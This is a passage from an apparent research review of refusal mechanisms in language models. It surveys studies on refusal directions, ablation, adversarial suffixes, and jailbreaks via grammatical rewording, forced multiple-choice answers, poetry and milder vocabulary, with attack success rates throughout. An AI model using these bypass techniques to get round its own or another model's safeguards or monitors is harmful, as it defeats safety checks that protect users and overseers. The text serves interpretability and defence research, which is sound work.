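| Lack of ability | Safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported medium | Safety | 26 | 30 |

The unsteered model is a poor baseline for the last three increases, which look small because it already gives safety reasons about half the time. In a separate test on 25 prompts, the original directions for requests that treat the model as a person and for requests beyond its abilities made Gemma cite its limitations in every refusal. After rewriting, most replies gave safety reasons instead. This suggests that the directions depend more on the kind of refusal than on the topic, although two of the six rewritings had no such effect. The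 paper's explanation for these two is that a clearly harmful request still draws a safety refusal however someone phrases it.

In one pair of prompts, an explicit question about removing evidence of a crime led to a safety refusal, while a vague version without the incriminating words led to a request for clarification. A lower reading on a safety direction for a reworded request could therefore mean that the model declined for another reason, not that it was about to comply.

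### Cones of refusal directions

The 11 directions come from different kinds of prompts. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for several directions behind the refusal of harmful requests alone. They started from a random direction, rather than one computed by averaging activations, and adjusted it step by step until it met much the same criteria that the 2024 study used to choose among its candidates.

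They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Take two directions at right angles. Their combinations with positive or zero weights fill the quarter of a plane between them, and three directions fill one corner of a three-dimensional space. In general, directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to each other define the cone

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

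The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would subtract refusal. A cone is a concept cone if every direction inside it controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. But as the number of dimensions grew, the weakest of the 256 directions they sampled from each cone became less effective, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

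Two directions at right angles can still belong to the same mechanism. Removing one from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point, but later layers compute with the altered activation and may write less along the other direction. The team found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

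They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if ablating either leaves the cosine between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer studied:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big), \qquad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu\big)$$

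The search found several directions that approximately met this condition, both with the difference in means and with each other. Later directions were less effective on their own. But when the team ablated the directions together in Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each one added, and from the fourth onwards it exceeded the rate for the difference in means. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers didn't produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal, though the search used the same target responses for all of them, which the team had generated with the original refusal direction.

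Adding text to a prompt can also affect these components. The team trained adversarial suffixes to suppress the first independent direction, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36 per cent of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. The training also rewarded agreement with the request, so the suffixes may have weakened other components too.

### Do the two claims conflict?

The two tests from the 2024 study mostly don't settle whether refusal is one direction or several. They show that one direction can control refusal, but other directions could control it too. In the example with components A and B, ablating either one takes the plain request below the threshold, and adding enough of either makes the model refuse a harmless request. A, B and the difference in means would therefore each pass both tests.

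In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. One direction was enough for safety refusals in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B, and directions from different extraction methods often worked about equally well. Even five directions weren't enough for refusals caused by an instruction to refuse everything, and ablating the safety directions had little effect on them.

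The number of directions that work isn't a reliable count of mechanisms either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that for small interventions, two steering vectors have the same effect if they differ only by a component that doesn't affect the output. Their experiments cover traits such as politeness rather than refusal, but the argument is general. The test of independence is therefore better evidence about the number of mechanisms than the existence of a cone.

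In some models the claims do conflict. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ablated the difference in means in four sizes of Qwen3, a family of models that reason before answering. The attack success rate was 80 per cent in the 1.7B model and 51 per cent in the 4B model, but only 7 per cent at 8B and 6 per cent at 14B. With another extraction method, ablating more directions in the 8B model raised the rate from 20 per cent with one direction to 62 per cent with three and 73 per cent with five. Yet only the main direction reliably induced refusal when added.

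Training may influence how many refusal directions a model has. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied the first token (roughly, the first word) of the refusals that a model is trained on. If $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$, the effective number of dimensions, called the stable rank, is $1/\max_k f_k$. It is 1.25 if 80 per cent of refusals begin with the same token and 10 if ten opening tokens are equally common. In OLMo 2 1B, when the openings were more varied, refusal activations were spread over more dimensions and refusals were harder to remove by ablating one direction. A single dominant direction may therefore arise partly because many training refusals begin with the same stock apology.

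There is also evidence that some components respond to wording. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and examined how its activations shifted. The dominant direction responded mainly to harmful subject matter and predicted refusal. A smaller one responded to words that set up a hypothetical scenario, and it weakened the dominant direction. Removing another made the model stop refusing one style of jailbreak but not others. The team had trained the model on those styles, so the result shows that such components can form, but not how common they are in ordinary chat models.

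## Does changing only the grammar or the answer format weaken the refusal signal?

Changing the grammar of an English request comes about as close as possible to changing only its style, because a command and a question about the same act can share nearly all their content words. A poem or a role-play adds material that could dilute or hide the harm. If changing only the grammar can turn a refusal into an answer, the model must be relying on something besides the harmful content.

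### The past tense

Interest in grammar began with *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024). Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a language model to rewrite 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1 per cent of the requests when asked directly, 57 per cent after a single rewrite, and 88 per cent when up to 20 rewrites of each were tried. Questions about the future worked less well, at 61 per cent on GPT-4o and 5 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53 per cent for the past tense on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

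These models date from 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data in which 5 per cent of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests. Attack success fell from 74 per cent to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3 to 22 per cent.

OpenAI's o1 models reason before they answer, and in successful attacks the summary of that reasoning included a statement that the request might be harmful. The model then often treated the request as historical and answered anyway. This fits the disconnection account, but the model may also have classified the historical version as less harmful. That would not be unreasonable, because asking how people once did something is slightly different from demanding instructions.

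Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, studied four open models. For each, they took requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and traced which attention heads contributed to the harmful answers. Switching those heads off lowered attack success from 42 to 29 per cent in Llama-3.1 8B, but only from 38 to 34 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Switching off random heads changed it by one or two points. In Llama, a simple classifier using the output of the most informative head could tell past from present tense with 77 per cent accuracy, so these heads carry some information about tense.

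Park and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm but that the refusal mechanism fails to activate. Their experiments support the claim about refusal, but none of them measures harm recognition, so for that claim they rely on earlier work by Zhao and colleagues.

### Eight grammatical forms

The past-tense rewrites turned commands into questions as well as changing their tense. To separate these changes, Klerings and colleagues took the same 100 harmful requests, along with 100 harmless ones on similar topics, and had a language model rewrite each command as a statement, a conditional, a noun phrase, and four kinds of question (present, past, future and passive). They tested 16 models from eight families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

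Every model was vulnerable, most of all to requests in the conditional, which raised attack success over commands by 15 points (Tulu-3 70B) to 71 points (Apertus 8B). Turning a command into a present-tense question raised attack success, and putting the question in the past tense raised it further, so mood and tense both contribute. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, and in three families the larger model had the wider gap.

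These figures count a request as successful if the model gives a harmful answer in any of ten tries, which magnifies small weaknesses. If a model answers a request one time in ten, the chance of at least one answer in ten tries is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent. For Gemma-2 2B, the gap between commands and conditionals was 60 points over ten tries but 24 points when only the model's most likely reply was counted. The 60-point gap is the right one for judging the risk from a persistent attacker, though the 24-point gap is closer to what activations measured on a single run can explain.

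### Does the model still register the harm?

Klerings and colleagues adapted the cluster method of Zhao and colleagues to test whether the models had stopped representing the harm. Zhao's team read a single token, but Klerings's team averaged over all the tokens in the prompt and averaged the probe's score over all layers. They built the probe from 70 per cent of the harmful and harmless commands and tested it on the other 30 per cent in all eight forms. Accuracy stayed around 70 per cent across the forms, while attack success varied widely, and they concluded that harm recognition is intact.

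The probe's steady accuracy counts against the simplest version of the recognition-failure account, in which a conditional makes harmful requests in general look harmless. But "intact" is too strong. The probe's accuracy is only about 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and the models' own refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better than that. When the requests came as commands, Qwen2.5 7B refused 99 per cent of the harmful ones and 35 per cent of the harmless ones, which amounts to sorting 82 per cent correctly. The equivalent figures are 87 per cent for Apertus 8B and 90 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. These models evidently have information about harm that the probe doesn't pick up, and that information could weaken when the grammar changes even if the probe's accuracy doesn't. This is more likely because the probe averages over every token, and rewording leaves most of the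 content words in place.

An overall accuracy can also hide a loss in the few requests that matter. Gemma-2 2B's most likely reply was a harmful answer for 24 of the 100 harmful conditionals. If a probe with 70 per cent accuracy lost the harm signal in all 24, it would miss about 17 requests that it would otherwise have caught, and its accuracy over all 200 harmful and harmless requests would fall by only about 8 points. Each test set had 60 prompts, which gives a sampling error of about 6 points on a single split. It would be more informative to test the probe only on requests that a model refuses as commands and answers in another form, and to read it at the last token of the request. (Whether any probe can establish recognition is a wider problem.)

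However, a result in the paper's appendix suggests that a model may represent harm differently in different grammatical forms. Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to scramble its activations when it represents harmful content. If that representation were the same in every grammatical form, the breakers should trigger equally often in all of them. In the two models the team tested, harmful commands reliably triggered the breakers, while the other forms mostly led to an ordinary refusal. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the model may process the forms through different pathways. The breakers might also have learned to respond to commands in particular, in which case the result shows a flaw in the defence and little about the harm signal.

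### Steering with a grammatical feature

If the harm signal survives, something else must be keeping the refusal signal low. Klerings and colleagues searched for it in Gemma-2 2B with a method from Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. The method starts from the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15 and the last token, here called $R$. The gradient of $R$ with respect to an activation $x$ at an earlier layer is the direction in which a small change to $x$ would raise $R$ fastest. Each sparse-autoencoder feature $j$ at that earlier layer, with direction $d_j$, gets the score

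$$g_j = d_j \cdot \nabla_{x} R$$

A high score means strengthening the feature would strengthen the refusal signal. The team computed these scores on harmful conditionals that the model answers, because these prompts are near the boundary between answering and refusing. Using a separate collection of ordinary text, they kept only features that were more active in commands than in conditionals. From the top 50 in each of the first five layers, they picked by hand those whose labels concerned grammar or phrasing.

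The strongest feature was in layer 5 and had an automatically generated label about imperative verbs and commands. The model had answered 97 harmful requests across the seven other forms, and strengthening this feature made it refuse all of them.

| Requests | Change to the feature | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, not commands, answered | Strengthened | 100% refused |
| Harmful, not commands, answered | Random features strengthened instead | 18% refused |
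| Harmless, not commands, answered | Strengthened | 55% refused |
| Harmful commands, refused | Weakened | 8% answered harmfully |
| Harmless commands, refused | Weakened | 36% answered |

For the harmful commands, the paper also gives a looser figure of 23 per cent, which counts replies that went along with the request without containing anything harmful. The team found similar features, with labels about instructions, in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Strengthening them restored refusal in 98 per cent of cases in Llama and 97 per cent in Qwen.

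The 100 per cent figure is less surprising than it looks because the team selected the feature for raising $R$, then chose the steering strength that raised $R$ most. The random features were steered at the same strength but were not selected for their effect on $R$. A stricter control would use features with equally high scores and no connection to grammar. Lee and colleagues, who did not filter for grammar, had already found some in the same model and layer. Their highest-scoring features mostly represented harmful concepts, such as scams and infectious disease, and strengthening these made the model refuse innocent requests. The new finding is that features related to wording also contribute to refusal.

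It's doubtful that these features are "purely syntactic", as the paper describes them. Two others on the list respond to "how to" phrases, which are common in questions, and they restored refusal in 96 and 91 per cent of cases. A feature for requests for information and suggestions did so in 78 per cent. These features all seem to respond to somebody wanting instructions, which is partly a matter of meaning. The filter doesn't rule this out. Its commands came from television dialogue and Wikipedia discussions and its conditionals from a different corpus, so a feature could pass because of what the texts were about.

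The reverse test starts with a command and weakens the feature, which is closer to what rewording does. This produced harmful answers to 8 of the 100 commands, and weakening the most effective of the other features produced 14. Rewriting the same requests as conditionals produced 24, so no single feature accounts for the whole effect of the grammar, though several together could.

Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a soft AND-gate that needs both harmful content and the form of a command. As evidence, they show that three models refused at most 1 per cent of everyday requests phrased as commands. But a simple sum with a threshold fits these results too. If harmful content counts for 0.8, the form of a command counts for 0.4, and the model refuses above 1, it will refuse a harmful command (1.2) but answer both a harmful conditional (0.8) and an everyday command (0.4). One could test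 between the two explanations by strengthening the command feature on everyday requests, which would eventually cause refusals under a sum but never under a true AND-gate.

### Commands in the training data

The paper traces the effect to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. Klerings and colleagues classified the last sentence of each user prompt in the public datasets used to train Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3. Between 59 and 87 per cent were commands, depending on the dataset and training stage, and the rest were questions.

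Real prompts are more evenly split between commands and questions than the training data, which leans heavily towards commands. In the sample of real prompts in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, commands fell from 34 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2025, while questions seeking information stayed at about a third. Counting only those two kinds, commands made up 51 per cent in 2023 and 47 per cent in 2025. In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, however, the safety examples are more balanced than the rest of the training data, so a shortage of refused questions can't be the full explanation. The paper attributes the problem to the whole dataset's lean towards commands.

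A retraining experiment tests the link more directly. The team fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1 8B three times on a tenth of Tulu-3's data. One run had no safety examples. In the other two, safety examples made up 1 per cent of the data. They were all phrased as commands in one run and in a mixture of forms in the other. The table gives attack success over ten tries, in per cent.

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
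|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

After training on mixed forms, the rate for conditionals fell from 85 to 8 per cent, and scores on four general benchmarks barely changed. However, the rate for commands rose from 0 to 23 per cent, making them the new worst case. Klerings and colleagues attribute this rise to the smaller number of safety examples phrased as commands, combined with a dataset that otherwise teaches the model to follow commands. The paper describes the drop for conditionals as a fall in the worst case, but the overall worst case fell from 85 to 23 per cent, which is still a big improvement.

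Attack success already varied with grammar in the run without safety examples, from 27 per cent for statements to 90 per cent for conditionals. Conditionals and past-tense questions had the highest rates, as they did after training on commands only. The safety examples therefore can't explain all of the difference between forms. The base model may respond differently to different forms, or the automatic judge may be more likely to call the answers to some forms harmful. Training on commands widened the gap between commands and conditionals from 52 points to 85. The experiment shows that the choice of safety examples can make the dependence on grammar much stronger or weaker.

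### A question followed by "Yes"

Klerings and colleagues used the refusal signal to select features and steering strengths, and reported their results as refusal rates. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, measured how far the signal itself drops. Their design also accounts for the fact that someone who asks whether a claim is true hasn't asserted it. A model that treats a hateful claim and a question about that claim differently might be responding to their meanings rather than their grammar.

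In 108 matched sets, the open model Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 29.6 per cent of harmful claims written as plain statements, 8.3 per cent of the same claims written as questions, and 19.4 per cent when the question was followed by "Yes", which asserts the claim again. Adding "Yes" restored about half of the refusals lost by turning the statement into a question. Similarly, several image generators produce a sign with a question and a tick more often than one with the plain statement.

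In 13 of the sets, the model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. When it answered the version with "Yes", its output endorsed the original claim in all 13 cases, so it had evidently picked up the restored meaning. To find out what still differed internally, Xu and colleagues recorded the activations at layer 52 of 64, over the last 21 tokens of the prompt. Writing $z_P$ for the statement's activations and $z_{QA}$ for those of the question with "Yes", they added the difference

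$$m = z_P - z_{QA}$$

to the second run. This restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases.

That result is close to guaranteed. Since $z_{QA} + m = z_P$, the intervention replaces the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that the model had refused, and the model uses them from layer 52 onwards. The result does show that whatever determines whether the model refuses or answers must largely be present in those 21 positions by that layer, but it can't show what that is.

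In a later analysis, Xu and colleagues split $m$ into a part that lies along the line between the statement's activations and the question's, and a remainder at right angles to it. The first part alone restored refusal in 11 of the 13 cases, while the remainder and random directions restored it in none. So most of the effect of $m$ comes from leftover "questioning" that the word "Yes" did not undo. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the line runs from an answered version of each request to its refused version, and moving along it towards the refused end ought to help restore refusal.

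Two further tests don't depend on the request's own refused version in the same way. In the first, the team built a refusal direction from a separate set of 64 scenes and removed it from the effective part of $m$ at the last two tokens. Recovery dropped from 11 cases to 1, so the effective part works mainly through the refusal direction. In the second, the team averaged $m$ over the 13 cases and added this fixed correction to 15 new requests that the model had answered. The model then refused 11 of them, compared with at most 2 when the team added random directions of the same size. The correction caused only 2 new refusals among 26 harmless controls.

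The fixed correction answers the objection better, because nothing in it comes from the new requests. But it also weakens the paper's description of the mechanism, because when the team averaged only the part of $m$ associated with questioning, the correction restored refusal in just 2 of the 15 cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that averaging may remove directions that work for individual requests, and that the smaller size of this correction may also have contributed.

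They also measured the refusal signal directly in 105 further samples. Turning the statement into a question lowered it in 99 of them, and adding "Yes" recovered 63 per cent of the drop. This is the most direct evidence that a grammatical change weakens the refusal signal, but part of the drop could come from how the refusal direction was computed. The team computed that direction from refused and answered prompts, with statements and questions mixed in both groups. Because the model refuses statements more often, the two groups also differ in grammar. At the refusal rates in the 108 sets, statements would make up 78 per cent of the refused prompts and 43 per cent of the answered ones, so the direction would include about a third of the average difference between a statement and a question. A refusal direction computed from statements alone would avoid this.

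The study shows that the model can treat a claim as asserted and still give a weaker refusal signal than it gives for the plain statement, which is close to the disconnection account. Whether the harm signal also weakened is unknown, because the study doesn't include an internal measure of harm.

### Forced single-letter answers

A prompt can also restrict the form of the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The team gave Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B two versions of each question. One listed the options and asked for a single letter, and the other left out the options and allowed a free answer. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions that Llama refused in most of its free answers. They also chose the correct letter about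 as often for those questions as for ones they never refused.

For questions that Llama mostly refused, the cosine with the refusal direction at layer 11 was between 0.11 and 0.12 in the free-answer version and about 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice version. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03, so the amount above that baseline fell from over 0.08 to under 0.01. The paper describes the change as a threefold reduction, which understates it.

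However, the two versions place different text just before the measured token, which can greatly affect the measurement. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies a jailbreak that forces the opening words of the model's reply. The projection onto a harm direction fell from 2.80 to 0.22 under the attack, but forcing an irrelevant, harmless opening lowered it further, to −0.82. The paper therefore treats its measurement as illustrative, since the number depends on which words occupy the measured position.

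In the free-answer version of WMDP, the cosine was higher for questions that Llama refused more often, but this difference disappeared in the multiple-choice version. If the new text had only shifted every cosine by the same amount, the difference would have remained. Qwen showed the same ordering, but its cosines were all close to zero and came from only 67 refused questions, so the finding rests on Llama alone.

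The team then tested the answer options separately from the instruction to reply with one letter. With the options alone, the probability that Llama's answer would begin with "I", its usual opening for a refusal, was still about 0.5. Adding the instruction cut this to 0.05 for all three wordings the team used, whether it was in the system message or the user's. The options alone therefore don't suppress refusal. But the instruction makes every ordinary opening word less likely, including the first word of a refusal, so this measure can't distinguish a weaker tendency to refuse from simply following the format instruction. The cosine at layer 11 is more informative because it doesn't depend on the first word of the reply.

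The paper's explanation is that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, the team switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads from the same layers had little effect. The rise in "I" was small, and it didn't occur in Qwen. Competition from these heads also can't explain why the refusal signal is already weak at layer 11, because the heads are in roughly layers 24 to 31, and later layers can't influence earlier ones while the model reads a prompt. The instruction must have had an effect before those layers.

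These measurements don't show whether the model still represents the question as harmful, but its behaviour offers a hint. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, found that forcing a choice among harmful options raised harmful answers across 14 models, and that adding an option to refuse brought them close to zero in several of the more capable ones. A model that takes the option to refuse must have detected something wrong with the request, which favours the disconnection account for those models.

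## What happens inside a model when a request is written as a poem?

Rewriting a request as a poem usually changes far more of its words than changing its grammar does. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average across 25 models, unsafe answers rose from 8 per cent of harmful requests in prose to 43 per cent in verse. The study measured only the models' answers and did not establish the internal cause.

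The unsafe answers suggest that the models understood the poems, since it's hard to give useful instructions for a task without knowing what it is. But a model could work out the task and still not represent it as harmful, so the answers are consistent with both accounts. Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that some smaller models refuse more often because they can't decode the metaphors. The pattern appears in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, where the rate of unsafe answers to verse rises with size from 1.5 to 6.1 per cent, but it is less clear in Google's three Gemini 2.5 models, whose rates are within two percentage points of each other.

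### Attention patterns in Qwen3-14B

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of one model, Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off. They gave it 2,397 harmful prompts, 1,197 in prose and 1,200 in verse. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.4 per cent of the prose prompts and 46.9 per cent of the verse prompts.

The team recorded attention while the model wrote the first 50 tokens of each answer. At every step, each attention head gives each earlier token a weight, which sets how much that token contributes to what the head computes. With 40 layers of 40 heads, this comes to a huge amount of data per prompt, and prompts of different lengths aren't directly comparable. So the team reduced each prompt to 72 numbers. They divided the answer into three phases (early, middle and late), the layers into four groups and the prompt's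 tokens into six: figurative language, the harmful instruction, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the", and punctuation. If $A^{(t,l)}_{h,s}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to prompt token $s$ at step $t$, the feature for phase $p$, layer group $c$ and token group $g$ is

$$f_{p,c,g} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in p,\; l \in c,\; s \in g}\; \max_{h}\, A^{(t,l)}_{h,s}$$

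There are $3 \times 4 \times 6 = 72$ of these. The team then trained probes on them to predict whether the prompt was verse or prose and whether the answer was unsafe.

| What the probe predicts | Prompts | Accuracy (%) | Always guessing the commoner class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | All | 98.5 | 50 |
| Safe or unsafe answer | Prose | 67.3 | 50 |
| Safe or unsafe answer | Verse | 65.8 | 53 |

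Probes that could pick up non-linear patterns did about equally well. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model recognises poetic form, and that verse triggers distinct processing that is "largely independent of harmful-content detection". The first conclusion is reasonably safe, but the second is an inference that the experiment does little to support.

The biggest problem is that all 2,397 prompts are harmful. A study of harm detection needs harmless prompts too, because the thing to measure is whether the model treats the two differently. The safety probes predict what the model did with a harmful request, which is a fact about its behaviour. They would look the same if the model represented every poem as harmful or none of them. The study also has no reading along the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction, and attention weights show only where a head looks, not what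 it adds to the residual stream. (The paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how far attention weights explain a model's behaviour at all.)

The weak result for safety probably reflects the limits of the 72 features more than those of the model. By the fiftieth token of an answer, a reader can usually tell whether the model has refused, so the model's activations must carry that information by then. The features recover only a little of it. They keep only the largest weight across the 40 heads, without recording which head produced it, and they average layers 7 to 39 together. The refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues selected in Llama-3 8B and Qwen 72B came from layers at relative depths that fall within that one group. Probes on full activations do much better on familiar attacks. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* reports that probes trained on 10,800 attempts using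 35 methods predicted success with strong accuracy but transferred poorly to other families of attack.

The little that the safety probes found also relates to harm. In both prose and verse, the features that contribute most to predicting a safe or unsafe answer measure attention to the harmful instruction, according to the paper's appendix.

The 98.5 per cent result also needs caution, because the probe may be partly detecting length. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and an attention head's weights always sum to one, so each token in a longer prompt gets less weight on average. The average weight is at most 0.02 in a prompt of 50 tokens and at most 0.006 in one of 165. Taking the largest weight across heads makes this relationship less exact but is unlikely to remove it. An effect of length would fit two of the team's observations. Higher average attention to function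 words and punctuation predicted prose, and the poems formed a compact cluster while the prose prompts spread widely. Testing prose of the same length as the poems would show how much of the difference is due to verse.

### Rhyme, metre and missing words

Before measuring attention, the team tested which parts of a poem matter. They grouped poetic devices into sound, word choice, syntax, rhyme, metre, stanza form and imagery. For each device, and for some combinations, they took 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts. They removed the device or combination from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and added it to prose that had drawn safe ones.

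No single device decided the outcome. Changing one device switched about 16 per cent of the answers, on average, from unsafe to safe or the reverse. Removing rhyme turned 5 of the 30 unsafe answers into refusals. The sample is small (the 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 34 per cent), and some borderline answers would probably change after any edit, even one that left the poetic devices alone.

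Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. To make the lines rhyme, the team had also replaced explicit hazardous words with milder ones, and they found that the rhyme itself wasn't the cause. When they tested word choice directly, moving the explicit terms from the prose to the poems consistently changed the model's answers, but swapping in moderately neutral terms did not.

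Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that verse gets harmful requests answered because it accumulates irregularities and loses explicit vocabulary. The vocabulary explanation is better supported. As evidence for accumulation, they show a poem that kept drawing a harmful answer until they had removed almost all of its poetic devices, one after another. But removing the last metaphors also means stating the request literally, so the return of explicit words could explain the refusal just as well.

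The main comparison has the same problem. The poems differ from the prose in form, length and how openly they name the harm, so the jump from 10.4 to 46.9 per cent can't be attributed to verse alone.

### What milder wording does to the two signals

Single words can move the refusal signal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) combines 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each pair containing a harmful word and a neutral one of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". It places each word at the end of the prompt and computes a refusal direction from the difference between the two activations, averaged over many prompts and words. On prompts and words not used to compute the direction, the harmful word gave the higher projection in 95 per cent of cases. A related test on eight models inserted words at different places in the prompt. In every model, the size of the shift predicted the increase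 in refusal rate, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.77. These experiments added harmful words to prompts. Removing such words from a harmful request should have the opposite effect, but that is an inference from these results.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, comes closer to taking that step. The study uses 647 harmful requests, each in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version, which differ in how openly they state the aim. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same. Given eight tries at each version, Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It answered 344 requests only in a direct or indirect version. For 297 of these, two automatic graders both found at least one answer harmful when judged against the original request.

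Karne then measured requests along the harmfulness direction at their last token, in standard deviations of ordinary harmless prompts. Requests that the model refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9 standard deviations above the harmless average, depending on the wording, and requests it answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5. The 344 requests scored 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer version than in the blunt one. Their scores along the refusal direction fell in the same way.

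These drops fit the recognition-failure account. So if someone measured the harm signal for the poems and found it low, milder vocabulary could explain the entire drop.

Karne's result may also mean that the harmfulness direction partly measures bluntness. Karne tested a similar idea in Qwen3Guard, a content guard, by computing the average shift from indirect to blunt wording using only harmless prompts, then adding that shift to the guard's activations for indirect harmful requests. The text of the requests stayed the same, but the share the guard flagged rose from 26 to 96 per cent, and its harm reading rose by 3.8 units on its own scale. Bluntness alone can therefore raise a harm reading, at least in this guard. Karne didn't repeat the intervention in Gemma, so it's unclear how much of the 3.8-unit drop in Gemma's reading came from weaker recognition of harm and how much from the change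 in tone.

### Hypotheses about the cause

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, whose laboratory ran both poetry studies, argue in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (January 2026) that verse is plentiful in pretraining text but scarce in safety training, so refusal doesn't extend to it. They call this mismatched generalisation, following earlier work on jailbreaks. When a request is embedded in a story, they argue, the task of interpreting the story also competes with refusing.

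Mismatched generalisation alone doesn't determine which signal fails, but it fits the disconnection account better. Base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts, so a model probably learns to represent harm during pretraining, when it also sees a lot of verse. It learns to link harm to refusal later, from examples that are mostly prose. The harm signal should therefore survive in a poem, while the link to refusal should be weak. This argument has a gap, though, because harmful requests in verse are surely rare in pretraining, even if verse is common.

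Models' responses to requests in other styles are at least consistent with the hypothesis. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models on harmful requests rewritten in five humanities styles, none of them verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 3.8 per cent for the direct requests to about 55 per cent for the rewrites. Like the poems, however, the rewrites change much more than style, because they also conceal the goal and add an interpretive task.

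The agenda's second hypothesis is that literary prompts produce different attention patterns from plain prompts with the same intent. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* has since confirmed this for one model. The test was weak, because almost any theory would predict some difference between a poem and a short prose paragraph, even one in which verse has no effect on refusal.

The third hypothesis is that the same poems work on many models because neural networks converge on similar structures in their weights, whatever their starting point or training task, and so share the same weaknesses. The evidence on jailbreaks in general is mixed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares 150 small models prompt by prompt. Their rates of non-refusal correlated at 0.984 when two models came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 when they came from different runs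 on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed too. So models share many weaknesses, even across datasets. But the attack template that worked best on one model remained the best after a new pretraining run in only 27 per cent of pairs. With verse, the rise in unsafe answers ranged from 3 points for Anthropic's models to 62 for DeepSeek's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. If models have a common structure, something else, most likely safety training, largely determines whether it leads to harmful answers.

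The essay *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) attributes poetry's jailbreaking effect to unlikely word choices, which move the input into "subspaces where refusal policies are weak or nonexistent". That could be true, but it is a claim about activations, so supporting it would require measuring them.

### The missing measurement

No published study has measured verse or literary prose along the refusal direction or the harmfulness direction. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest a related test for future work, in which researchers would look for a direction that represents a "poetic processing mode" and check whether weakening it makes the poems less effective.

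*HARC* reports that other jailbreaks affect a model's harm and refusal signals in different ways before the answer begins. A well-known persona prompt lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. An attack that rewrites requests automatically pushed the harm signal below zero and raised the refusal signal, while an attack that hides requests in code lowered both. Verse could follow any of these patterns, so its effect can't be inferred from these results.

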